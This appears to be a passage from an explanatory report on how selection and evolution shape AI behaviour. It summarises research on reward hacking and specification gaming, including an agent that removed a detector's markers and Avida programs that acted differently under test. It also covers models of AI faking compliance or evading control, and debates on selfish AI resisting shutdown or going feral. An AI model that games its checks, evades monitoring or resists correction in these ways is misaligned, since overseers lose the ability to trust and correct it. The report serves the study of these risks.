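The share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when ρ is 0, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. With ρ at 0, selection raised the average share to about 35%, because the test favoured beliefs that looked good whether or not they did harm. Even at 0.8, some deceptive beliefs spread to the whole population, and which ones varied from run to run.

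The final average test score was between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation was, so developers who saw only the scores could not have told a population with many harmful beliefs from one with none. Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but barely changed how many deceptive beliefs they ended up with.

Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs had the same average signal, 0.7, but opposite average true values, 0.7 and −0.7. Neutral beliefs had little signal or true value. The test could remove neutral beliefs but could not separate benign from deceptive ones, so the average true value fell to about zero when the three clusters started roughly equal in size.

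Eicher finds it troubling that when only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Much of this rise probably comes from a difference in counting. The 10% figure covers only beliefs from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% figure covers any belief with a negative value and a positive signal, which probably includes many from the neutral cluster. If the other 90% was split evenly between benign and neutral beliefs, removing every neutral belief would raise the deceptive cluster's share only to about 18%.

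Mutation, which swapped in beliefs from the whole pool, let models score much higher on the test. Under strong selection, average fitness reached 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. True value with mutation fell from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection. That drop is small enough to be chance, but true value clearly did not rise with the large gain in test scores.

In the last set of simulations, Eicher tried ways to improve the testing. One method replaced weak questions with new ones aimed at common deceptive beliefs. Used alone, it did not significantly change test scores and lowered true value by 0.060, which Eicher suggests may be because it temporarily disrupts the population. Another method gradually improved the match between signal and true value. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 4.4 percentage points and true value seemed to rise slightly, but fitness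 fell by 0.101. Eicher calls this sacrifice of fitness "economically destructive", though a lower score is not necessarily a loss when the test has become better at detecting harm.

Combining better detection, changing questions and mutation worked best. True value rose by 0.122 and the share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 percentage points. The paper's conclusion says that fitness also improved, but its results show no significant change. Eicher did not test the three in pairs, so the gains may have come entirely from better detection and mutation.

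The simulation assumes that beliefs act independently, that every model holds the same number of them, and that all evaluators are alike. More importantly, it assumes that a harmful belief affects a model's spread only through the test. This makes it too pessimistic, because it leaves out customers who stop using a harmful model and companies that withdraw it. But it also leaves out models that behave differently when they are being tested, as Avida's programs did, which makes it too optimistic. The simulation shows how a flawed test can spread harmful beliefs, but it can't predict how often real tests will do so.

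### Which loopholes are easier to close?

Agents can exploit a score, but people can check it against the behaviour it was meant to reward. If a creature with a high score for jumping never jumps, the score is wrong. A survival-only world allows no such check, because agents that leave many copies have done exactly what selection favours. The cannibals were a mistake only because Yaeger had hoped for something else, and he had to run another experiment to find out why they did so well.

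AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and a scoring function rates the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who used it over three months and more than 2,300 experiments. They routinely revised their criteria, and often discovered what they wanted to measure only after seeing early results. AlphaEvolve cannot alter the scoring function, but its programs can still exploit it, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the function wrongly scores as a good result. The researchers therefore built an interface where users can try out an experiment before a long run and another AI agent checks the set-up for known weaknesses.

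Catching cheating early matters more in evolution than in a single search, because offspring can inherit the cheat. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its descendants fill the population. In the paper's system, Vesper, a separate AI agent reads the code of each program that passes evaluation, and any program the agent judges to be cheating cannot become a parent.

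Such a check is itself an added criterion, and programs can evolve to get past it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. The researchers tried to reduce how often agents wrongly claimed to have used a tool. One agent scored highly by removing the markers that the detector relied on, despite instructions not to change them. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking code, so hiding it helped but did not fully solve the problem.

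AI models that learn from rewards have the same problem even without evolution. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every model tested exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring in most of the eight settings. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate of exploitation, and countermeasures reduced but did not eliminate it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every leading coding model tested tried to game its reward, despite the researchers' efforts to secure the environment. Some models detected that they were in a benchmark and still tried.

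These results are a reason not to trust an unchecked score, but they don't favour survival-only selection. Its loopholes are harder to recognise, and its results are hard to predict even when the designer understands the main selection pressure. Ray (1995), in *Complex Structures*, reports that eight runs of Tierra under selection for short programs began with the same ancestor but settled at lengths ranging from 23 to 43 instructions.

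Even when designers add a score, agents can still exploit flaws in the simulated world. Some of Sims's swimming creatures reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. This worked because the simulator miscalculated fast movements, which a better definition of swimming speed would not have fixed.

Implicit fitness still matters when there is a score. Evolved computer programs, for example, often fill up with useless code. If a program needs all 20 of its instructions, a random change to any instruction hits working code. Adding 80 instructions that do nothing cuts that chance to one in five. The longer program scores no higher, but its offspring are more likely to work as well as it does, so useless code spreads. Evolution then slows down because long programs take longer to run and fewer mutations change what they do. When researchers let the mutation rate evolve, hoping to speed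 up adaptation, the rate fell to zero.

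## How does selection settle conflicts between a task and a rule of conduct?

A designer who has seen a program delete its answer files to get a perfect score will probably want to add a rule against it. The rule is a second criterion, and an agent will sometimes have to choose between finishing its task and obeying the rule. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out which choices selection favours. Their running example is an AI assistant asked for a document, which can either complete the task by sending it or follow a rule of conduct by withholding it.

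The model follows a lineage, meaning all the copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation and takes either the task action or the conduct action. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy, and no copy knows in advance which it will be. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none. Lineages can still grow, shrink or die out, but this differs from survival-only selection because an outside judgement decides which copies reproduce.

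### Why the fastest-growing lineage hedges

Suppose the environment rewards the task with probability p, and a share f of the copies takes the task action. The lineage grows by a factor of m × f when the environment rewards the task, and by m × (1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Growth factors multiply over the generations, so their logarithms add up. In the long run, the average logarithm per generation settles at

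growth rate = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

The slope of this expression is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is positive when f is below p, zero when f equals p, and negative when f is above p. Growth is therefore fastest when copies take the task action exactly as often as the environment rewards it, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

The table shows this calculation for p = 0.8. The last column uses m = 2 and gives a lineage's size as a multiple of its starting size after eight generations that reward the task and two that reward conduct.

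| Share taking the task action | How often a copy succeeds | Growth rate | Relative size after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | log m − 0.693 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 68% | log m − 0.500 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 74% | log m − 0.545 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 79% | log m − 0.929 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 80% | extinction | 0 |

A copy that always takes the task action succeeds most often, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. With m = 2, the expected size of a task-only lineage after ten generations is 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, times its starting size, compared with about 22 times for the matching lineage. But the task-only lineage has an 89% chance of being extinct by then, and its high average comes entirely from the 11% chance that it grows 1,024-fold.

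The growth that a lineage gives up by choosing some other f is

loss = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It compares how often the environment rewards each action with how often the lineage takes it. At f = 0.5 the loss is 0.193, so each generation the lineage shrinks to about 82% of its previous size relative to the matching lineage. Small errors reduce growth only slightly, and doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. At f = 1 the loss is infinite. The same result appears in gambling as the Kelly criterion, a rule for dividing a stake among possible winners so that it grows fastest.

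Matching is a way of hedging, not a sign of good judgement. When the environment rewards following the rule, 80% of the copies in the matching lineage still break it, because they can't tell that this is one of those occasions. Anything an agent can observe counts as part of the situation, and each situation has its own p. Where people never reward the task, p is zero and the fastest-growing lineage never takes the task action. Selection in the model therefore favours firm rules where people's judgements are predictable, and a mixture of actions only where they are not.

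The argument predates its use for AI. Brennan and Lo proposed it in *The Origin of Behavior* (2011) to explain why people who repeatedly guess the outcome of a biased coin often guess heads about as often as it comes up, although they would win more often by always guessing the likelier side. In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012), they describe animals that can nest in a valley, which floods when it rains, or on a plateau, which is too hot in the sun. If three seasons in four are sunny, the fastest-growing type nests in the valley three quarters of the time.

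People's guesses about coin flips are weak support for this explanation. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy in human and non-human primates* (2022) discusses a rival one, that people match because they are looking for patterns in the sequence. People who match on sequences without a pattern do better than others on sequences that have one. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, point out that many species stick with the better option. They looked for how matching arose in simulated animals that evolved to predict repeating sequences, a task with no shared disaster to hedge against. The derivation holds whichever explanation of human guessing is right, but only for copies that meet its assumptions.

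### Three ways to choose

A designer rarely knows p for every situation, so Brennan and colleagues compared three policies that do not require it. They tested the policies in a simulation of 144 equally likely situations, which differ in their task stakes (how much completing the task is worth) and conduct stakes (how much the rule matters), both ranging from 0.25 to 3. When the conduct stakes are below 2, people weigh the two stakes against each other. When the conduct stakes are 2 or more, as in 60 of the situations, people never reward the task.

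The first policy always takes the task action. It is the best possible policy in a "sandbox", a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Among people, the environment rewards conduct in 61% of generations, so a task-only lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average, even with a perfect sandbox record.

The second policy gives each kind of stake a fixed weight, as in a weighted sum of two objectives, and takes the task action with probability

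f = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × task stakes − b × conduct stakes))

The weights that lose the least growth in this environment are a = 2.18 and b = 2.98. When conduct stakes are 2.5 and people never reward the task, an agent with these weights breaks the rule 0.5% of the time at task stakes of 1, 29% at 3, about 78% at 4, and more than 99% at 6. Every rule has a threshold of task stakes above which the agent is more likely to break it than keep it, and in this case the threshold is about 3.4.

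Raising the weight on conduct raises the point at which the task outweighs the rule, but does not remove it. Setting a to zero removes it, but then the agent takes the task action at most half the time, even where people nearly always want the task done. In the simulated environment, this raises the growth loss from 0.074 to 0.32 per generation.

Part of this failure comes from the test environment. People's judgements change abruptly at conduct stakes of 2, a change that a weighted sum of the two stakes cannot reproduce. A designer could add a third term that heavily penalises breaking the rule above that level, which would help a lot within the range of stakes tested. But a large enough task reward can still outweigh any finite penalty.

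The third policy learns from experience. For each situation it counts how often the situation has come up, n, and how often the environment rewarded the task, k. It then takes the task action with probability

f = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

The extra 1 and 2 represent one imaginary reward for each action, so that the agent can choose before it has any experience. An agent that has met a situation ten times and seen the task rewarded eight times takes the task action with probability 9/12, or 0.75. The formula doesn't include the stakes, so offering more for the task has no effect, and the agent's behaviour changes only when the pattern of rewards changes. Brennan and colleagues call this learning "socialization" when people supply the rewards.

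After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, the learned policy's growth loss was 0.005, a fifteenth of the loss from the best fixed weights. It took about 1,260 generations to overtake the fixed weights, and it was better only on average. In 20 of the 60 situations where people never reward the task, it still broke the rule more often than the fixed weights did, because even after 139 encounters that all reward conduct, it has about a 0.7% probability of taking the task action. In a situation it has never met, it takes the task action half the time, which is too often when the situation involves a confidential document. An agent that pools its experience of similar situations does better, if it can recognise which ones are similar.

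A population can behave this way without any individual agent learning. Suppose a population starts with many lineages whose values of f are fixed and spread evenly between 0 and 1. After eight generations that reward the task and two that reward conduct, lineages with values near 0.8 have grown most, and the population's average f is exactly 0.75. Selection performs the same calculation as the learner, but only if the original population has lineages near the right value.

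### How later training undoes good conduct

The learned policy follows whatever its environment rewards, even if the environment is a bad one. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times among people, who rewarded it every time for following the rule of conduct. Developers then train it in a sandbox that always rewards it for completing the task instead. After n encounters in the sandbox, its chance of breaking the rule is (1 + n)/(102 + n). This chance starts at about 1% and reaches one half after 100 encounters, the same number that formed the habit.

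The first violation comes much sooner than the reversal of the habit. Each encounter in the sandbox raises the chance of a violation by about one percentage point, so the expected number of violations grows roughly with the square of the number of encounters. The table shows how many encounters it takes to reverse the habit, and how many it takes before at least one violation is more likely than not, if an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter.

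| Memory | Earlier encounters rewarding conduct | Encounters to reverse the habit | Encounters before a likely violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Keeps everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Fades by 10% each time | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Fades by 10% each time | unlimited | 7 | 5 |

Having a hundred times as much good experience delays the first violation only about ninefold, and even less when many copies are at work. With 100 copies and 100 earlier encounters, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy breaks the rule at the first encounter, before they have learned anything from the sandbox.

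Memory matters more than the amount of training. An agent whose memory fades reverses its behavior within seven encounters, however long people have trained it. Fading memory also helps an agent keep up when people change their minds and unlearn what it learned in a sandbox. An agent that forgets nothing unlearns the sandbox slowly. After 100 encounters there, it needs 100 among people before it follows the rule half the time, and nearly 10,000 before it breaks the rule only 1% of the time. The order of training doesn't change the final counts, but an agent that goes from a sandbox to the public will break the rule among the public while it unlearns.

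### When a prohibition is better

A designer can avoid all this by building the rule in, so that the task action is unavailable in certain situations. Experience in a sandbox then can't undo the rule, but real experience can't correct it either. A middle option is to start the learner with a set of imaginary rewards for following the rule. The more of these it starts with, the less its behavior changes with real experience.

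Brennan and colleagues calculated what happens over 139 encounters with one situation, both if the designer is right that people never reward the task there and if the designer is wrong and people reward it 5% of the time. The right-hand columns show the results for 100 copies. If the designer is right, a single violation of the rule by any copy ends the deployment for all of them. If the designer is wrong, the deployment ends when people reward the task and no copy has taken it.

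| Imaginary conduct rewards | Rule right: expected violations by one copy | Rule right: deployment survives | Rule wrong: deployment survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | under 0.01% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | under 0.01% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

When one violation is fatal, the compromise of 10,000 imaginary rewards fails three times in four if the rule is right and almost always if the rule is wrong. The compromise makes more sense when a violation harms only the copy that committed it, because it nearly eliminates violations and still allows slow learning. The researchers recommend prohibitions where the designer is sure of the rule, and learning where judgements are uncertain or may change.

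The last column makes mistaken prohibitions look more dangerous than they usually are, because in the model, any copy that refuses a task people wanted done leaves no offspring. An assistant that wrongly withholds a document will annoy somebody, but its makers are unlikely to scrap it. If refusing copies keep half their usual offspring while rule-breakers still leave none, always refusing is the best policy whenever people reward the task no more than half the time, so a mistaken prohibition is no disadvantage at 5%.

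Under those gentler conditions, an agent can have most of the benefits of both approaches. It can keep counting rewards but always refuse to break the rule until its estimate of p passes one half. After 100 encounters that rewarded conduct, such an agent would not break the rule in its first 100 encounters in a sandbox, whereas the ordinary learner would probably break it within the first 12.

### Small neural networks

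Real agents don't keep a separate tally for every situation, so the researchers also trained small neural networks in the 144-situation environment. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, took the two stakes as input, and output a probability of taking the task action.

Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, while others used reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions. Within each group, some trained only on the newest observation and others kept replaying their whole history, with the same number of training steps. The networks spent 20,000 generations among simulated people and then 3,000 in a sandbox, about 21 encounters per situation. The results are averages over five runs.

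| Learner | Growth loss after training among people | Rule-breaking after the sandbox | Rule-breaking at task stakes of 6, before the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting policy | 0.005 | 13% | 50% |
| Predicts rewards, full history | 0.001 | 12% | 9% |
| Predicts rewards, newest only | 0.13 | over 99% | 8% |
| Repeats rewarded actions, full history | 1.1 | 0.01% or less | 69% |
| Repeats rewarded actions, newest only | 1.3 | 100% | 83% |

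The third column covers the 60 situations where people never reward the task. The fourth covers a test situation of the same kind, with task stakes twice as high as any in training.

The network that predicted rewards and replayed its history behaved much like the counting policy, and it also took longer to corrupt when it had more experience. After 14, 139 and 1,389 encounters per situation among people, it took 15, 129 and 1,197 encounters in the sandbox, respectively, to reverse its behaviour. The version without replay reversed after one encounter, whatever its history.

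Networks that repeated their rewarded actions settled on whichever action the environment rewarded more often, instead of matching probabilities. This is best for a single copy but disastrous for a lineage. Yet the network with a full history followed the rule almost perfectly in the sandbox, so a designer who cared about the rule and not about growth would have preferred it. Its 21 rewards for the task could not yet outnumber its 139 for conduct, but its resistance may not have lasted much longer. Like the fixed weights, it also had a drawback. It never broke the rule at the stakes it had encountered, but usually did when they doubled.

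The researchers tried to reduce rule-breaking in a network that trained on the newest observation by giving it an extra input that marked the situations where people never reward the task. Its rule-breaking at task stakes of 6 instead rose from 8% to 43%, although results varied widely between runs.

These experiments support the claims about memory better than the claims about selection, since none of the networks reproduced. Those that matched probabilities did so because they were trained to predict probabilities. Developers also train language models by reinforcement, which is closer to the training target that did not produce matching. Brennan and colleagues say it is still an open question whether language models behave as the theory predicts, and propose an experiment varying the stakes, the order of training and the use of past data.

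### When the assumptions fail

Hedging helps a lineage only because all its copies face the same judgement at the same time. Suppose each copy instead serves its own customer, and each customer independently has an 80% chance of rewarding the task. A lineage that always takes the task action then grows by a factor of 0.8m in every generation, with no risk of extinction, while the matching lineage grows by a factor of only 0.68m. Selection removes the conduct action altogether, although one customer in five wanted it. If the judgement is shared half the time, the best proportion of task actions is about 0.88, and if it is shared a tenth of the time, about 0.97.

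When a platform applies one standard to every copy, it creates a shared risk, and selection therefore keeps some rule-following in the lineage. Separate ratings from many customers do not have this effect unless most customers in a given situation care about the rule.

The result depends just as much on all-or-nothing reproduction. If p is still 0.8 and the judgement is still shared, but copies that break the rule when the environment rewards conduct keep a tenth of their usual offspring, the best share for the task rises from 0.8 to 0.89. If they keep a fifth or more, the best share is 1, and the lineage that grows fastest never follows the rule. In this example, a penalty that removes three quarters of rule-breakers' offspring would therefore have no deterrent effect.

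The model also assumes a lineage so large that the share of copies taking each action exactly matches the probability of that action. With ten copies and f = 0.8, there is an 11% chance that all ten take the task action, so even the best mixture has about a 2% chance of extinction in each generation. With 100 copies the risk is negligible.

The most important assumption for safety is that the environment rewards good conduct. In the formula, p is just how often the selection process rewards the task. If a careless evaluator rewards agents for sending confidential documents, the policy will learn to send them just as reliably. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents that generate variants of themselves, keep the one an evaluator rates best, and learn from there. When the evaluator favours the wrong behaviour, the agents' measured performance keeps improving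 while their true loss levels off above zero. Generating more variants only gets them to the wrong behaviour sooner. For example, if the environment rewards the task 80% of the time but the evaluator's target is 95%, the agents end up permanently losing 0.14 per generation.

A population can recover from this if it still contains a lineage with the right behaviour, and if real outcomes rather than the evaluator determine which lineages grow. Recovery is slowest when the evaluator is only slightly wrong, because the better lineage then has little advantage.

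Harsher penalties don't make up for poor evaluation. In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) let agents fake compliance or evade control as well as obey or disobey. Genuine compliance wins only when penalties are strong enough to make disobedience a disadvantage, but not so strong that faking or evasion works better than obeying. Avida's programs also evolved to get around a control, by not copying themselves while they were in the test environment. Even genuine compliance fades once the controls end, if following the rule reduces an agent's number of offspring and nobody compensates for the loss.

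## Will competition among AI systems favour selfish ones?

Developers copy, alter and discard real AI systems too, usually in competition with other developers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this is natural selection, and that it will probably fill the world with AI systems that spread at people's expense. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that AI development is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection.

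### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks begins with three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, which are essentially the variation, inheritance and selection that artificial evolution needs. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users adapt them to different purposes. Later systems resemble earlier ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training environments. Some systems also spread more than others, which doesn't require biological reproduction. For example, Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built its successor, Edge, on the technology behind Google's Chrome.

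Boudry and Friederich accept this, but the argument also needs two premises that are more controversial: that selection usually produces selfish traits, and that competition will leave developers too little freedom to prevent it.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. This definition is so broad that an AI that takes over a person's job can count as selfish even if it has no idea what a person is, and so can one that is generous to other AIs but not to humans.

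Hendrycks expects several such traits to spread. A system can spread by being useful or by merely seeming useful, for example by telling users what they want to hear. Systems that an organisation relies on every day are harder to switch off, so they tend to last longer. Systems that gain money and influence can achieve more for their owners, who then have more reason to use them. He also expects weak moral constraints to be an advantage, because an agent that only avoids getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it.

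Whether the extra options benefit the agent depends on how often people catch it. If the agent gains 2 units from an undetected offence and loses 50 from a detected one, breaking the law benefits it only when the chance of detection is below 2/52, or about 4%. Hendrycks expects supervision to weaken, because a company whose AI has needed no correction for months or years will be tempted to save money by checking it less.

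He doubts that the ways altruism evolves in nature will protect people. Returning favours makes sense for AIs only while people have something to offer. Hamilton's rule would favour AIs that help similar AIs, and groups made up only of AIs would probably outperform groups that included humans. He doesn't count on intelligence making AIs moral either. For that to protect people, moral truths would have to exist and be good for humans, and AIs would have to act on them.

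Hendrycks uses the history of AI to argue that competition limits developers' choices. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to neural networks, which perform far better but are much harder to understand. Hendrycks therefore finds the usual distinction between natural and artificial selection unhelpful, since companies choose which systems to keep largely in response to their rivals. Developers did give up transparency for performance, but this isn't evidence that AI systems became more selfish, and there may have been no transparent method that worked as well.

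Hendrycks suggests several partial remedies, hoping they won't all fail in the same way. Developers could train an AI to follow a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and build tools for inspecting the inside of a network. A coalition of AIs and people might restrain any single selfish system, and governments could regulate AI as strictly as they regulate aircraft.

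Most of these are added criteria, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to evolve ways around them. He compares the danger to Volkswagen's cheating, in which software reduced cars' emissions only during official tests. So he also wants companies and countries to cooperate to remove the competitive pressure itself. He would avoid giving AI systems legal rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems spread.

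### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich think Lewontin's conditions are too weak to predict what kind of agent will evolve. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how closely copies resemble their originals, whether small changes in design make only small differences to success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Rabbits are a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while empires are a marginal one because they grow at one another's expense but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

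AI development is also not a clear case of natural selection. Companies borrow ideas from one another, which tangles the lines of descent, and Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. Borrowing is less reassuring than they suggest, because bacteria also exchange genes across lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread. A better reason for doubt is that engineers often make large, planned changes. A slight tendency to resist being switched off can't build up over many generations if engineers keep replacing the parts responsible for it.

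Boudry and Friederich care most about how far intelligent agents direct selection, especially by choosing what to copy. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Domesticated dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, but people have bred many to be gentle and obedient, and a dog that attacks someone is often killed or kept from breeding. Cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that AIs undergo it, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

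On their account, AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, adds that companies rush to fix chatbots that, for example, encourage suicide, and that some models have become so cautious that users find them boring. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, however, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

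Commercial hens complicate the comparison with breeding. Breeders controlled their reproduction and had no use for violence, but most of the commercial hens in the shared cages described earlier died young. The breeders selected for egg production, which probably favoured aggression too. Breeders who control reproduction get docile animals only if they select for docility, which requires being able to recognise it.

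Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's observation that human breeders can act only on external and visible traits, whereas nature can act on every internal part. This limit is a problem for AI developers, who can observe how a system behaves in tests but understand little of what produces that behaviour. Boudry and Friederich answer that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about genes, despite occasional accidents such as poisonous potatoes. But unlike a potato's toxicity, an AI system's behaviour may change when it is being tested.

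There are two replies to the worry that AIs will hide their selfishness. An AI that hides selfish aims must already have them, so hiding can't explain where they came from. And natural selection could produce those aims only if they built up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against them.

The first reply is too quick, because selection in Avida favoured programs that stopped copying themselves during tests, even though they had no aims to hide. The second reply is stronger, since Charles Ofria noticed what was happening and eventually stopped it.

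Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection would probably favour AI systems that resisted being switched off or reprogrammed if systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for money and computing time. This could happen by accident if human error let a system escape. Boudry says Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich is now less worried about evolution but still worried about other ways AI could go wrong.

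### Spreading and caring

The dispute is about which systems spread, not what they care about. A behaviour is altruistic in the evolutionary sense if it reduces the individual's own reproduction and increases that of others, whatever the motive. Parents who look after their children out of love also spread their own genes, so their care isn't altruistic in this sense. A doctor who treats other people's children only for the salary, and has none of her own because the work takes too much time, may be an evolutionary altruist without caring about anyone.

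Even if selection favours AIs that promote their own spread, those AIs may still care about people. If people prefer to keep and copy assistants that care about them, caring will help an assistant to spread. Something similar happened with dogs, whose friendliness towards people is one reason there are so many of them.

People can select only for signs of concern, which an AI could fake. An indifferent AI could behave just like a caring one for as long as that was useful, then betray its owner when it expected to get away with it. To do this, it would have to know that people were judging it and be patient enough to wait for an opportunity. Developers might be able to weed out indifferent systems before they develop these abilities.

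A caring AI also has more freedom than this comparison suggests. It could break a rule to prevent serious harm, or put its resources into growth while competition is fierce and help people later. But postponing help is risky for the people who need it, and an observer would find it hard to tell an AI that does this from a selfish one.

We therefore can't infer what AIs will want from Hendrycks's prediction about spreading. But some of the harms he describes don't depend on what AIs want. For example, a system can put thousands of people out of work whether or not it cares about them, or is capable of caring.

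### When the breeders are competing

The two sides disagree about how much people with foresight control the spread of AI systems, and whether competition leaves those people free to choose the systems they would prefer. For example, a dog breeder with foresight has little freedom to reject an aggressive but profitable dog if doing so would put her out of business.

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that competition need not make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. Security failures at Pan Am before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to expensive legal settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

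These examples show that competition doesn't always erode safety. They are less informative about cases where the buyer doesn't suffer from the danger. Unsafe planes endanger the passengers who buy tickets, but a company that buys a deceptive sales agent may profit while its customers lose. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has many uses and its workings are obscure, though they don't think either feature favours selfishness.

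Boudry extends the argument to rival states, since no government wants an AI that turns against it. That is surely true, but governments may still take the risk. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but are sure they will lose if only the enemy uses them. They might reasonably choose the weapons, and so might the enemy, even though both would be safer if neither did.

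Caution by most developers may not be enough either. Suppose that ten companies have equal shares of a market, and one of them starts selling an AI that is more profitable but harder to switch off. If its sales grow by 5% per quarter relative to the others, it will have half the market after 45 quarters, or about eleven years, without any company having chosen this result, even if all ten planned carefully.

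The calculation reverses if customers avoid the riskier system or regulators penalise it. A penalty that cut the company's sales by about 5% each quarter would cancel its advantage, unless the company could avoid the penalty by moving abroad. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion depends on such pressure existing, and they admit that nobody can predict exactly which pressures will shape future AI.

They also argue that highly intelligent AIs would take control of their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This is plausible for a single AI with no rivals. But several competing AIs might be like the ten companies, each able to plan its own future but not to control the outcome of the competition.

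### Losing what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that unchecked competition among intelligent beings could remove things that people value but that don't help anyone reproduce. This concerned him more than the possibility of selfish agents harming others.

He describes two possible futures. In one, human minds that run as software hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it more efficiently. If efficient thinking doesn't require consciousness, this could end in an advanced society where nobody is conscious. In the other, minds remain conscious but give up play, art, humour and friendship, because minds that only work and copy themselves multiply faster. These activities may once have helped people reproduce by displaying their health or talent, but future minds might find ways to prove their abilities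 that take fewer resources.

Suppose one group reinvests everything it earns and grows by 5% a year, while another spends some of its income on music and friends and grows by 4%. If the groups start out equal, the first will be about 120 times as large as the second after 500 years. The second group will still have grown enormously and needn't disappear as long as there is room for both. It is in danger once resources run short, or if the larger group decides to take the smaller group's resources.

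Bostrom proposes changing the fitness function of future intelligent life, meaning whatever determines which kinds of beings multiply. This report calls that implicit fitness. Taxes and subsidies could change it. In the example, a yearly tax of just under 1% of the faster group's wealth would remove its advantage.

The policy would have to cover everyone, because a group that escaped the tax would outgrow those who paid it. Bostrom therefore concludes that, under certain conditions, only global coordination could prevent these outcomes. This would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and a dictatorship could be worse than the competition it replaced.

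Hendrycks has a related worry that AIs able to edit their own values will come to value only their own spread, because those with other values will fall behind. Breeding friendly AIs wouldn't be enough to prevent either outcome, since friendly systems can also lose ground to those that put no resources into being friendly, unless someone keeps rewarding friendliness.

### An economy of language-model agents

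*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) describes a working system in which agents survive or disappear according to the wealth they earn. All the agents use the same language model, whose weights never change. They differ in their written instructions, their wealth and the fixed amount they bid for a chance to act.

At each step of a task, agents whose instructions apply to the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it acts first. The last agent to act receives the reward for the result. Suppose a planning agent wins with a bid of 2, and a calculating agent then wins with a bid of 5 and solves the problem for a reward of 8. The planner pays 2 and receives 5, while the calculator pays 5 and receives 8, so each gains 3.

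Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes those that run out of money. It makes altered copies of the richest agents and tries corrected versions of failed ones, with the language model rewriting their instructions. Each newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals so that it gets at least one chance to act.

On a set of mathematics problems, the best run raised accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent that could attempt whole problems. But the average over all runs was 43.9%, so the economy did not reliably beat the single agent. On questions about company finances, the economy did better, averaging 52.5% compared with the single agent's 45.0%. When the researchers stopped introducing corrected versions of failed agents, the average fell to 26.0%.

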